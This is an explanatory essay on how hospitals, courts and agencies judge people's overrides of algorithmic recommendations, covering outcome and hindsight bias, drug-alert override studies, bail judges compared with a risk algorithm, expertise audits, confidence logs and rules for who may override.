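Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, explain why the notes matter so much. A result can be a clue to what the decision-maker knew, but it adds nothing once the reviewer has all the same information. It can also improve later estimates, just as drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck helps you estimate its mix of colors. But the decision-maker couldn't have known the result in advance.

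A bad result is therefore a sensible reason to review an override. But a hospital that reviews overrides only after bad results will never question the doctor who scanned the man with the fast pulse.

### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Reviewers who know the result tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which is called hindsight bias. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; first published 1975), students read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal. Students who didn't know how it ended put the chance of a British victory at 33.8% on average. Those who were told the British had won put it at 57.2%, even though they were asked to judge from the same account.

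In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students the ending and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. They still overestimated what they would have predicted. Attempts to repeat that experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's replication record, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists a success with 890 participants, but *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) reports no clear difference among 431 Brazilians.

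Outcome bias is a separate error, in which people rate a decision lower because it turned out badly, even when they know the exact odds. Baron and Hershey had 20 students rate a physician's decision to perform a heart operation that relieves pain and adds about five years of life but kills 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the average rating was 0.85 when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with 692 people, some of whom read that the patient had made the choice himself. The average was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. Even the few participants who said outcomes shouldn't count gave lower ratings after a failure.

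Doctors who review other doctors' work make both errors. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, sent four emergency cases to 191 Dutch physicians. Each physician was randomly assigned to read that the patient had done well, that the patient had done badly, or nothing about the outcome. The table shows, for three of the cases, how many physicians rated the care as adequate.

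| Case, with the quality of care the researchers intended | Good outcome | No outcome given | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain, good care | 88% | 84% | 44% |
| Injury, below-average care | 43% | 31% | 9% |
| Chest pain, poor care | 24% | 8% | 5% |

A bad outcome made good care look inadequate, and a good outcome led some physicians to excuse poor care. The outcome made no difference in the remaining case, a headache patient who received excellent care. Physicians also showed hindsight bias. They put the risk of a bad outcome in the abdominal case at 15% when they didn't know the result and at 32% when they knew it had gone badly.

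According to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), hindsight bias arises when people don't realize how much an event has changed their view of the world. Reviewers can't easily correct for an effect they don't notice, so telling them to be careful may not be enough. A hospital can do better by having someone remove the outcome from the file before the reviewer reads it.

### The reviewer's questions

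Suppose a reviewer gets the file of the woman who reacted to the dye, with the scan result and everything after it taken out. The reviewer can work through six questions in order:

1. What did the doctor know at the time? She had the 10% estimate and the pharmacy record. The reviewer should also count anything she could easily have looked up. If the chart listed an earlier reaction to the dye, she should have known about it even if she never opened that page.
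2. Did the system already have the fact? It knew about the prescription but not that the woman hadn't collected it. If the hospital had connected the system to pharmacy records, the doctor would have been counting the same fact twice.
3. Did she check it? The woman might have had tablets left over or used another pharmacy, and asking her would have taken a minute. A reviewer should expect less checking when the patient is collapsing.
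4. Would the fact move the probability past the threshold? If the woman had stopped her tablets, her chance of a clot was about 40%, far above 15%. A known allergy to the dye would make the scan more dangerous and raise the threshold, perhaps above 40%.
5. Did she write down her reason before she knew the result? A note from before the scan that says "blood thinner not collected since May" is much better evidence than an explanation she gives at the review. A missing note doesn't make the decision wrong, but people's memories of their reasons can shift once they know what happened.
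6. Would she do the same in similar cases? If she saw three other patients that month with uncollected prescriptions and scanned none of them, something else about this woman probably prompted the scan.

The doctor does well on these questions if she asked about leftover tablets and the chart didn't mention an allergy. The reaction to the dye was bad luck. The doctor who saved the man with the fast pulse fails the second question, and she needs to hear that even though her patient survived.

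The questions need slight changes for other kinds of override. If a nurse acted on a worry she couldn't explain, the reviewer can ask whether she recorded it at the time and what she did to test it. If a doctor accepted the estimate but had a different aim, the fourth question becomes whether the patient shared that aim.

### How experts rate overridden drug alerts

Hospitals have tried this kind of review on a large scale with drug alerts. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, drug interactions, high doses and poor kidney function, and doctors can usually dismiss the warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts.

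Those rates are less alarming than they sound, because Poly and colleagues cite several studies in which many of the alerts were clinically irrelevant. For example, software may warn about combining two blood thinners when the doctor is replacing one with the other. A system that produces many such alerts isn't accurate, so a doctor needs much less reason to override it.

Researchers usually judge overrides by writing criteria based on guidelines and clinical experience, then having pharmacists or physicians check patients' charts against them. Overriding an allergy alert might count as appropriate if the patient had taken the drug before without a reaction. Karen Nanji of Massachusetts General Hospital led two of the largest studies. In the outpatient study, doctors overrode 82,889 of 157,483 alerts, and experts rated about half of the overrides appropriate, according to HealthExec's *Study*.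 AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019) reports that doctors in the hospital study overrode nearly 340,000 alerts in three years, and that about 60% of the overrides were appropriate.

| Type of alert | Appropriate overrides, outpatients | Appropriate overrides, hospital patients |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 92% | 97% |
| Duplicate drug | 82% | 98% |
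| Interaction between drugs | 12% | 62% |
| Patient's age | 39% | 26% |
| Kidney function | 12% | 2% |

A single override rate hides differences between types of warning. Doctors were nearly always right to dismiss warnings about duplicate drugs but nearly always wrong to dismiss warnings about the kidneys. A reviewer with an unfamiliar case should therefore start by assuming that the override was probably right if the warning was about a duplicate drug, and probably wrong if it was about the kidneys.

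The ratings also depend on the criteria. Slight and colleagues, in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, rated 68% of overrides of interaction alerts in primary care as appropriate, compared with 12% in Nanji's outpatient study of the same three years. They sampled the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, but that is unlikely to explain the higher figure. Reviewers within each study agreed closely (0.84 and 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but two people who apply the same rule can agree even if the rule is too lenient. Cho and colleagues, in *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, judged 29% of overrides of kidney alerts appropriate, mostly because the patient's kidney function had dipped or fluctuated only temporarily.

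The most common reasons doctors gave for overrides in the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed were "will monitor" and "patients have tolerated before". Both are easy to click without thinking, but a reviewer can check them. If a doctor gave "will monitor" as the reason and nobody ordered a blood test, the reason did little to justify the override.

Five of the 23 studies measured harm, and all five found more after inappropriate overrides than after appropriate ones. In six intensive care units at a Boston hospital, pharmacists rated 82% of 2,448 overrides appropriate. Patients had a possible or definite drug injury after 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. Reviewers assessed the injuries without knowing the pharmacists' ratings. Most of the injuries were only possibly due to the drug, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the pharmacists'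 criteria identify real danger. About five in six inappropriate overrides led to no detected harm, so a hospital that investigated only injuries would have missed them.

### Training a system on its overrides

Reviewing overrides by hand is slow, and some developers would like systems to learn from them directly. AI companies already train chatbots by asking people which of two answers is better. In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out that a doctor who rejects a recommendation and does something else has made the same kind of comparison, with more expertise and with a real patient whose progress the system can follow. The researchers all work at Altitude, which would presumably benefit if the idea caught on, and they report no test results yet.

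Their proposal doesn't treat every override as a correction. It distinguishes five causes:

- The doctor knows something about the patient that the system doesn't.
- The doctor has the same information and disagrees.
- The doctor agrees but has no time to act that day.
- The clinic's rules require something else.
- The doctor lacks the skill or confidence to do what the system recommends.

Singh and colleagues worry most about overrides caused by a lack of skill. Suppose a system correctly recommends that family doctors start a heart drug, but 35 of 50 refer the patient to a cardiologist instead because they have never prescribed it. If the system counted every response equally, it would learn to stop recommending the drug. Singh and colleagues would give more weight to clinicians with more skill in that area. If we treat the responses as votes, each of the 15 skilled doctors has to count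 more than 35/15, or about 2.3, times as much as each of the others for the right answer to win.

The weak point is how the system estimates skill, which it does partly by checking how well its current model predicts a clinician's choices. A doctor whose patients often tell her they have stopped taking their tablets will make choices the model can't predict, so she may look unskilled because she has information the model lacks. Singh and colleagues would put her overrides in the first category and use them to add the missing input. But doctors don't label their overrides, so the software has to guess the category. The researchers propose checking the finished model against patients' outcomes, and they admit that this requires careful work to separate the effect of a decision from how sick the patient already was.

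Nanji's figures show that whether a system should learn from overrides depends on the kind of override. A system that learned from overridden duplicate-drug alerts would drop unnecessary warnings. If it learned from overridden kidney alerts in the hospital study, it would learn the wrong thing about 98% of the time. Frequent false alarms can also make overriding a habit, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, and a habitual override gives no information about the patient.

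Singh and colleagues reply that drug alerts are one-off events with little context, whereas a doctor who manages chronic illness sees the same patients and recommendations for years. That should help the system distinguish considered patterns of overrides from careless ones. But they estimate that each clinician would respond to 400 to 600 recommendations a week. At that rate, one every four to six minutes of a 40-hour week, few doctors could weigh each one properly.

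They themselves warn that once a system stops making a recommendation, doctors can no longer accept or override it, so the system gets no new responses that could show it was wrong to stop. Until there are test results, a safer plan is to have experts review a random sample of each type of override with the outcomes hidden, and to let the system learn only from the types they mostly find justified. Before dropping a warning altogether, the system should keep showing it in some cases so that someone can notice if patients still need it.

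## Judging a person's overrides over many cases

A reviewer can decide from one file whether an override was reasonable. With thousands of files, a court or hospital can also assess whether a person's overrides lead to better results than the system's recommendations would have. This is hard in many jobs because a large share of the outcomes are never recorded.

### Mistakes that leave no trace

When a bail judge releases a defendant against an algorithm's recommendation, the court later learns whether the defendant returns for his hearing and whether the police arrest him again. When the judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody learns what that person would have done outside jail, so the records reveal mistaken releases but can't distinguish mistaken detentions from correct ones. Researchers face this problem of selective outcomes whenever results appear only for cases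 decided one way.

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 bail cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 18% of the algorithm's recommendations. They released 3,142 defendants whom it recommended detaining and detained 3,784 whom it recommended releasing, including those who couldn't pay their bail. More than half of the overrides were therefore detentions, where no one could observe how the defendant would have behaved if released.

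Of the defendants whom judges released against the algorithm's recommendation, 29% missed a court date or were arrested again, compared with 14% of those released in line with it. This gap does not by itself show that the overrides were poor, because the algorithm had already rated the first group as riskier. If 50% of the high-scoring defendants who stayed in jail would have done the same if released, the judges chose well among a risky group.

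Guessing at the missing outcomes doesn't help much either. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm is 98% if we assume every detained defendant would have behaved, and zero if we assume they all would have offended.

### Comparing judges at the same release rate

Judges also differ in how lenient they are. A judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct, even if she is very good at telling who is risky. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who releases 80% of her defendants, they ask what would have happened if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

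In this comparison, a judge's misconduct rate can differ from the algorithm's only if she ranks defendants differently. If she uses the same ranking with a different cutoff, the two rates will be the same.

In an invented example, two judges each see 100 similar defendants:

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants released | 70 | 90 |
| Released defendants who misbehave | 11 (15.7%) | 16 (17.8%) |
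| Number who would misbehave if the algorithm released as many | 8 (11.4%) | 18 (20.0%) |
| Judge compared with algorithm | 4.3 points worse | 2.2 points better |

The strict judge has the lower misconduct rate, but he is worse at assessing risk. He could have released the same number of people with three fewer failures.

The court's records contain the first two rows but not the third, because judges detained some of the people the algorithm would have released. To fill the gap, the researchers relied on how the court assigns judges. The judges work in rotation, so which judge hears a case depends almost entirely on when the police made the arrest. Judges who cover the same kinds of shift therefore see similar defendants.

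Suppose we want the misconduct rate for everyone whose score is among the lowest 70%. Some judges release 80% of these defendants, and 9.4% of those released misbehave. Other judges release 90%, and 10.4% misbehave. If we extend the line through these two points to a judge who releases all of them, the rate is 11.4%, or eight out of 70. Angelova and colleagues repeated this for a range of cut-offs. At most of them, many real judges had released nearly everyone below the cut-off, so little extrapolation was needed.

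### How the judges did

On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random.

The last result sounds impossible for people who do this every day, but the estimates behind it are simple. Of the defendants whom the judges released, 15.9% misbehaved. If the city had released everyone, the researchers estimate that only 14.7% would have. Taken literally, the people in jail were slightly safer than the people the judges let out. (Releasing everyone would have lowered the rate of misconduct, but the number of offences would still have gone up, because about 1,950 more people a year would have been free.)

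However, the comparison with chance is unreliable. The 14.7% has a standard error of one percentage point, so it is not clearly different from 15.9%. When the researchers fitted the line in other ways, the share of judges who did worse than chance ranged from 41% to 92%. Among defendants charged with felonies, that share was only 14%. The comparison with the algorithm is much more reliable, because the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm stayed between 74% and 98% in every check.

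The study's results are also more reliable for the judges as a group than for any one judge. Its 62 judges each released about 500 defendants on average. If 16% of 500 defendants misbehave, luck alone can easily move a judge's rate by three percentage points in either direction, which is more than the average effect of the overrides. Before the researchers corrected for this noise, 76% of the judges appeared to do worse than the algorithm. The 90% figure comes from a correction that assumes the judges' true differences follow a bell curve.

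Still, the differences weren't all luck. Judges' results in the first half of the period predicted their results in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise.

The method also assumes that this city's judges follow the law and aim only to prevent misconduct. The results were similar when the researchers counted only violent arrests or weighted each offence by its cost to society. A court couldn't use the same method to grade Virginia's sentencing judges, because they may lawfully have other aims.

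### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a more skilled group of 19 and a less skilled group of 43. They used a generous standard, counting a judge as more skilled unless their estimates showed with at least 90% certainty that the judge did worse than the algorithm. On average, the more skilled group's misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than the algorithm's, and the less skilled group's was 3.5 points higher.

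The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, so a chief judge who looked only at override rates would have learned very little about which judges overrode it well. Experience and law degrees didn't clearly distinguish the groups either, but judges who had been police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the skilled group.

The two groups also made similar use of the facts available to the algorithm, such as prior arrests. The researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions from those facts alone, then estimated what the misconduct rates would have been if the judges had always decided as the model predicted. The rates were almost the same for both groups. The skilled judges' actual decisions did 1.7 points better than their predicted ones, and the other judges' did 2.8 points worse. Departing from their usual patterns, presumably because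 of information the algorithm lacked, improved the skilled judges' results and worsened the others'.

Much of this private information was in a written report, which the judges usually used to make up their minds before a video hearing of less than five minutes. The report included details the algorithm did not use, such as whether the defendant had a phone number. The less skilled judges were harsher towards people with an out-of-state address, although this did little to predict misconduct. They were also less strict about charges of violence against an adult, which were a better predictor.

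The researchers also asked the judges how much various factors mattered when they set cash bail, and 28 answered. Skilled judges were 16 points more likely to give above-average importance to private facts such as mental health, substance abuse and the defendant's finances, and 19 points less likely to give it to demographic facts, mainly race. With so few answers, each gap is only about twice its standard error, so the results are only suggestive.

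Judges also became stricter after their first case involving a defendant who was arrested for a serious violent crime, such as murder or rape, while out on bail. Over the next four shifts, their release rate for other defendants was 5.4 percentage points lower. The less skilled judges accounted for the drop. A graph in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows their release rate at its lowest, about 12 points below normal, two shifts after the case. Release rates fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and barely changed for white ones. The lower release rates did not noticeably reduce misconduct.

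A judge who feels unusually wary of a defendant could therefore consider whether the feeling came from someone else's case that she heard the day before.

The skilled judges may have done better partly because they set more useful conditions, and not only because they knew whom to release. They were 9 points more likely than the other judges to order drug or alcohol treatment and 13 points more likely to order supervision, either of which might keep people out of trouble. The other judges relied more on cash bail. The study treats each decision as either release or detention, so it can't fully separate the two explanations.

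Whatever the reason, some judges' overrides helped, which the average doesn't show. A court that knows only the average can't consider what rules to adopt in response to such unequal skill.

### Testing whether experts know something extra

The bail study needed near-random assignment and an agreed aim, which many workplaces lack. *Auditing for Human Expertise* describes a test for the narrower question of whether people have any useful information that a system lacks. Its researchers applied it to the doctors who treated bleeding in the gut, using the nine inputs of the Glasgow-Blatchford Score. The test works like this:

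1. Pair up patients who have identical values on all nine inputs.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the doctors' decisions, so that the patient they admitted counts as discharged and the other way round.
3. Count how many decisions would now be wrong.
4. Repeat the coin tosses 1,000 times and compare the results with the doctors' real decisions.

If the doctors know nothing useful beyond the nine inputs, their real decisions should do no better than the same decisions shuffled within each pair of patients.

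The researchers formed 1,000 identical pairs. Swapping the doctors' decisions within a pair makes a difference only if they admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two had a bad outcome. The doctors had admitted the right patient in 42 of the 44 such pairs. None of the 1,000 shuffled versions of their decisions did as well.

The test helps separate doctors' knowledge from their caution. If the doctors admitted the patient in a pair who needed it and sent the other home, swapping the two decisions adds one missed patient and one needless admission. The result therefore doesn't depend on how much worse it is to miss a patient than to admit one needlessly. Doctors can't pass simply by admitting nearly everyone, because pairs in which they admitted both patients don't count.

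But passing the test doesn't show that doctors should override the score. Only 44 of the 1,000 pairs were informative, mostly because the doctors discharged so few patients. The result covers the doctors as a group, so some of them may know nothing beyond what is in the score. And what the doctors knew may have been something simple that a hospital could add to the score, such as whether the patient takes blood thinners.

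Selective outcomes are less of a problem here than in the bail court. The hospital can see whether a discharged patient comes back within 30 days, and a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decides whether an admitted patient needs an urgent procedure. Admission might still make a procedure more likely, which would make the doctors look better informed than they were. The test is also harder to use with many inputs, because hardly any two patients will match on all of them. Even with nine inputs, 265 of the 1,808 pairs didn't match exactly when the researchers tried to pair almost everyone.

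### From extra information to better decisions

In a follow-up with the same patients, Alur and colleagues looked for cases where the doctors' knowledge would be worth using. They sorted patients into seven groups, chosen so that a short decision tree (up to three yes-or-no questions about the inputs) would be little help in identifying which patients within a group were at risk. Then they checked whether the doctors could identify those patients.

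In several groups they could, but adding the doctors' decisions to the predictions for all patients didn't clearly improve the predictions. The average squared error fell from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could be due to chance.

Using the doctors selectively looked more promising. One policy used the doctor's decision only in the group where it added most, and made the same decision for everyone within each of the other groups. It settled 86% of cases without a doctor. It admitted 97.4% of the patients who needed to stay, compared with 99.7% for the doctors. It also admitted 53.6% of those who did not need to stay, compared with 77.0% for the doctors.

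Among a thousand patients, about 420 of whom need to stay, this policy would avoid roughly 136 needless admissions but send home about ten more patients who need care. It is better only if sending home a patient who needs care is less than about 14 times as bad as a needless admission. The researchers warn that the policy may be unsuitable for real use, because guidelines call for such a rule to catch at least 99% of the patients who need care.

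Alur and colleagues also applied the approach to 500 chest X-rays that eight algorithms and three radiologists had checked for a collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists did about as well as the algorithms. But among the 148 patients whom all eight algorithms flagged, the radiologists did better on a measure of how closely answers track the truth. They cleared between 19% and 48% of the patients the algorithms had wrongly flagged.

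The radiologists also wrongly cleared some patients who did have it. The published percentages fit 106 patients with a collapsed lung and 42 without. On those numbers, the algorithms were right about 106 of the 148 patients by saying yes every time, and the radiologists were right about 107, 97 and 107. So their answers contained information that the algorithms' answers lacked, but letting them override the algorithms would have gained one correct diagnosis at best. (It might still be worth doing if a false alarm were much more harmful than a missed case, which seems unlikely for a collapsed lung.)

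These radiologists saw only the X-ray, so they had no information that the algorithm lacked, but they read the same image differently. A radiologist who could also examine the patient might do better.

### Hiring, blood thinners and parole

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer. Managers could still make exceptions by hiring an applicant with a lower rating when a higher-rated one was available. The firms never saw how the rejected applicants would have done, so the economists compared managers who had similar applicants. Those who made more exceptions ended up with worse staff, who left sooner. Their staff should have been better if the exceptions had reflected good private information.

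That is a stronger warning about frequent overriders than the bail study gives, since the better and worse bail judges overrode about equally often. But managers care about more than how long someone stays, and some may have knowingly hired people who were good at the job and likely to leave.

Doctors who treat atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, have guidelines on who should get blood thinners. Abaluck and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, used data from randomized trials to estimate which patients benefit most. As Angelova and colleagues summarize it, measurable differences in benefit didn't justify most departures from the guidelines, and many doctors' decisions were no better than random. Abaluck and colleagues estimated that stricter adherence could prevent about 24% more strokes. The trial data may not include everything a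 doctor knows, such as that a patient keeps falling over and could bleed badly, but it would take a great many such patients to account for most of the departures.

Angelova and colleagues also cite some evidence on the other side. Finkelstein and co-authors found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people do. Doctors and their relatives may know when the guidelines don't apply to them, or they may just be more confident.

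Parole officers in Georgia have a better record than the bail judges, at least when they override in one direction. The state scores each parolee from 1 to 10 and recommends standard, high or specialized supervision, but officers can choose a different level. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) studied 8,352 people whose scores were close to a cut-off between levels.

| Officer's decision | Parolees | Arrested again within three years |
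|---|---|---|
| Followed the recommendation | 6,157 | 62% |
| Chose closer supervision | 1,254 | 55% |
| Chose lighter supervision | 941 | 63% |

These raw figures don't compare like with like. For example, the parolees whom officers supervised more closely had fewer earlier drug arrests than the rest. Assamidanov and Powell therefore used the random assignment of officers to parolees to estimate the effect of the overrides themselves. They found that raising supervision reduced reoffending and that lowering it had no significant effect. (Powell worked for the state department that supervises parolees.)

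Raising supervision helped, but that doesn't show that the officers were good at choosing whom to supervise more closely. Bail judges have to predict what a defendant will do, whereas closer supervision can change what a parolee does. If it prevents seven arrests for every hundred people, whoever they are, officers who chose parolees at random would get the same result. A fairer test of the officers' judgment would compare the parolees they chose with an equal number chosen at random from the others near the same cut-off, with both groups getting closer supervision.

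The lenient overrides may also have been useful, since they saved officers' time without a detectable rise in arrests. But with only 941 cases, a small rise could easily have gone undetected.

### Why a person may never find out

Researchers can sometimes recover missing outcomes by comparing dozens of judges. Someone who works alone with a system can learn only from her own cases, and her overrides determine which outcomes she sees. Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan analyzed this problem in *Is Your Machine Better Than You? You May Never Know* (2023).

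In their mathematical model, a decision-maker supervises a machine that repeatedly recommends whether to act, for example by performing a biopsy. She finds out whether the machine was right only if she acts, because without a biopsy nobody examines the tissue. She cares most about the patient in front of her, so she won't perform a biopsy she thinks is unnecessary just to test the machine.

Suppose a doctor and an algorithm disagree about whether to biopsy each of 40 patients, and she always follows her own judgment. The algorithm recommends biopsies for 20 of them, six of whom have cancer. She biopsies the other 20 instead, three of whom have cancer. From those results, she learns that following the algorithm would have missed three cancers and spared 17 people a needless procedure. She doesn't learn about the six cancers she missed, so she can't tell that following the algorithm would have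 found twice as many cancers with the same number of biopsies.

She may also have performed hundreds of biopsies that both she and the machine recommended. Their results can show her how often the machine is right when she agrees with it, but not which of them is right when they disagree.

De Véricourt and Gurkan show that a decision-maker in this position may never learn whether the machine is better than she is, however many cases she sees. She keeps following it in some cases and overruling it in others. Under some conditions she may also conclude that the machine is better when it isn't. In their model she updates her beliefs sensibly each time she gets feedback, so the failure comes from the missing results and can happen without stubbornness or vanity.

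Real doctors get a little more feedback than this, because some missed cancers cause symptoms that bring the patient back. But that may take years, and the patient may go to a different doctor. A bail judge never finds out, even years later, whether he was wrong to detain someone.

### Keeping a log of confidence

Meehl suggested a way for a clinic to find out when its staff should overrule a formula. Whenever staff disagree with the formula, they write down their own prediction and how confident they are, before anyone knows the result. Once the clinic has enough cases, it can look for a confidence level above which the staff are right more often than the formula, and then allow overrides only above that level.

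Here is what such a log might look like, if both kinds of error are equally bad:

| Staff's confidence | Disagreements | Staff right | Effect of overriding every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 100 | 35 | 30 fewer correct decisions |
| Fair | 60 | 27 | 6 fewer |
| Very high | 20 | 14 | 8 more |

If the staff overrode the formula in all 180 cases, the clinic would make 28 fewer correct decisions. If they overrode it only when they were very confident, it would make eight more.

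Confidence often isn't a good guide, so the proposal uses the log to check it. For some people, the bottom row would look no better than the top one, and they shouldn't overrule the formula however confident they are.

A clinic should be careful with small numbers, though. Staff who were only guessing would get at least 14 out of 20 right about 6% of the time, and a clinic that looks at several levels of confidence, or at ten members of staff, is more likely to see such a result by chance. It should test the rule on the next batch of cases before relying on it. Staff may also call themselves "very confident" more often once they know they need to be to get an override, so the clinic has to keep checking that the label still means the same thing.

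The log can also mislead if the clinic sees outcomes only for the patients it treats. If the staff turn Jones away because they are very confident that he won't respond to therapy, nobody will know whether they were right. The clinic could avoid this by following the formula for a trial period while the staff record their objections. Jones would then get his therapy, and the clinic would learn whether the objection was sound. The clinic would also have to treat at least some of the patients whom the formula would turn away and the staff would accept.

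A trial like this is reasonable when the staff have only doubts. If they know that the patient is about to move away or has an allergy that the formula doesn't include, they shouldn't follow the formula just for the sake of the log. They can log those cases with a note of the fact, and the notes also give the clinic a list of inputs that the formula may need.

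## Deciding who may override and under what rules

Once a clinic has a log like this, someone has to turn it into a rule. The head of a hospital department, a court or a firm has four basic policies to choose from:

- No overrides: staff always follow the system.
- Free overrides: anyone may depart from the system for any reason.
- Listed grounds: anyone may depart from it, but only for a reason on a list, such as a stopped drug or a known allergy.
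- Earned overrides: only people whose record shows that they improve on the system may depart from it.

### Four policies for a mixed staff

Suppose a department has 20 doctors, and each wants to override the system 100 times a year. Five are skilled and would be right in 65 of their 100 overrides, while the other 15 would be right in only 35. If both kinds of error are equally bad, each skilled doctor adds 30 correct decisions a year and each of the others removes 30.

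Each doctor makes 100 overrides, ten of them based on a fact from the list. For every doctor, eight of those ten are right and two are wrong, so they add a net six correct decisions per doctor.

| Policy | Change in correct decisions per year |
|---|---|
| No overrides | 0 |
| Free overrides | 300 fewer |
| Listed grounds | 120 more |
| Earned overrides | 150 more |
| Listed grounds for everyone, free overrides for the skilled | 240 more |

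The ranking of these policies depends on the staff. If 18 of the 20 doctors were skilled, free overrides would add 480 correct decisions and the combined policy would add 552, so sorting the doctors would hardly be worth the effort. If no doctors were skilled and the system already had every fact on the list, the department should ban overrides.

Limiting overrides to listed grounds also works only if the list keeps other overrides out. If doctors pass off more than about 29% of their other overrides as listed ones, the department would do better with no overrides at all. Someone therefore has to check that the stated grounds are true, and a list that includes "clinical judgment" in effect allows any override.

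### What it costs to find the skilled doctors

The figures in the table apply only if the department already knows who is skilled. If the work of finding out offsets the benefit of 30 correct decisions a year, earned overrides are no better than listed grounds. The combined policy reaches that point at 120 correct decisions a year.

The department could find out by keeping Meehl's kind of log during a trial period in which doctors override only on listed grounds. Afterwards, any doctor who was right in more than half of their logged cases may override freely. With only five cases per doctor, a skilled doctor has a 74% chance of passing and each of the others has a 16% chance. Because there are three times as many of the others, about 3.7 skilled doctors and 2.4 others pass on average, and the good and bad overrides almost exactly cancel out.

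With 20 cases each, the pass rates are 84% and 2%, and the department gains about 92 of the possible 120 correct decisions a year. If a specialist needs half an hour to judge each case, the 400 cases take 200 hours, or a little over two hours for each correct decision gained in the first full year. That is little time to spend avoiding a missed clot, but a lot to spend avoiding a few unsold tubs of ice cream.

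Real differences in skill may be smaller than in this example, as they probably were among many of the bail judges, and many people override far fewer than 100 times a year. It could then take years of logged overrides to tell who is skilled and who is lucky, so limiting overrides to listed grounds would be safer.

### Green's objection

A quarter of the doctors in the example can beat the system. Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that policymakers tend to assume nearly everyone can. Of the 41 laws, guidelines and other documents he surveyed, 20 restrict decisions made by a computer alone, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human input.

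All three approaches rely on people to catch an algorithm's errors, and Green concludes that people mostly can't. They follow bad advice and override good advice, and neither training nor explanations reliably fix this. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which Green thinks is harder than making them.

He also worries that the promise of human oversight makes agencies comfortable with bad tools. If staff often need to override an algorithm, he says, the agency should improve it or stop using it. He is right, and his point casts doubt on guidance that treats frequent agreement as a sign of rubber-stamping. When a system is accurate, pressure to disagree more often will mostly produce bad overrides.

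Green would instead require an agency to justify the algorithm in writing, test how people use it before deploying it, and obtain public approval. When a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, he would let the algorithm decide mostly alone.

### A trial in which staff kept full discretion

The best reply to Green is a randomized trial in a large Colorado county. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied teams of about five social workers who meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A tool like Allegheny's scored each child from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal to foster care within two years. It relied mostly on the family's history with child protection services and didn't use the new allegation. The teams could see the scores for a randomly chosen set of families and were free to ignore them.

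The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months. Children whose scores the teams could see had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries afterwards. But the teams investigated no more families overall, and no more of those with high scores. They seem to have made better choices using other information. The children they decided not to investigate came to less harm than children whom teams without the tool left alone. Among the children they investigated, the share with injuries rose from about 6% to 11%.

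Judging by their notes, teams with the tool more often discussed siblings, custody and what was new in the family's situation. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams the work of piecing together the family's past, so they could think harder about the new allegation. In line with this, nearly all of the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty.

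Grimon and Mills estimated how well the algorithm could have protected children on its own, at best. Teams with the tool did slightly better than that, though the difference could be due to chance. Among children with the top score of 20 whom teams chose not to investigate, later harm was about 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams lacked the tool, but only 0.1 above when they had it. Forcing teams with the tool to investigate every such child would therefore have prevented little further harm.

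The evidence is only moderately strong. A fall in injury admissions this large would appear about 7% of the time if the tool had no effect, although the result for a broader index of harm was somewhat clearer. Repeat reports and removals to foster care didn't clearly change. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the overall research on human oversight as mixed.

Still, the trial is good evidence that people can sometimes do what Green doubts they can, and so is the behavior of the Allegheny call workers whom De-Arteaga and colleagues studied. In both places, the workers had information the tool lacked, so an office whose staff have no more information than the tool has shouldn't expect the same result.

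The trial also supports Green's demand for testing, because nobody could have predicted from the tool's accuracy that it would help most by changing what people talked about.

### Rules for the person who overrides

A department can try to improve its staff's overrides as well as restrict them. One simple rule is to have people record their own view before they see the recommendation. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) had 1,096 people predict whether defendants would break the terms of their release. On a scale where 1 is perfect, people without advice scored 0.719. The score was 0.770 for those who made their own prediction first and then always saw the algorithm's. The algorithm alone scored higher, at about 0.80.

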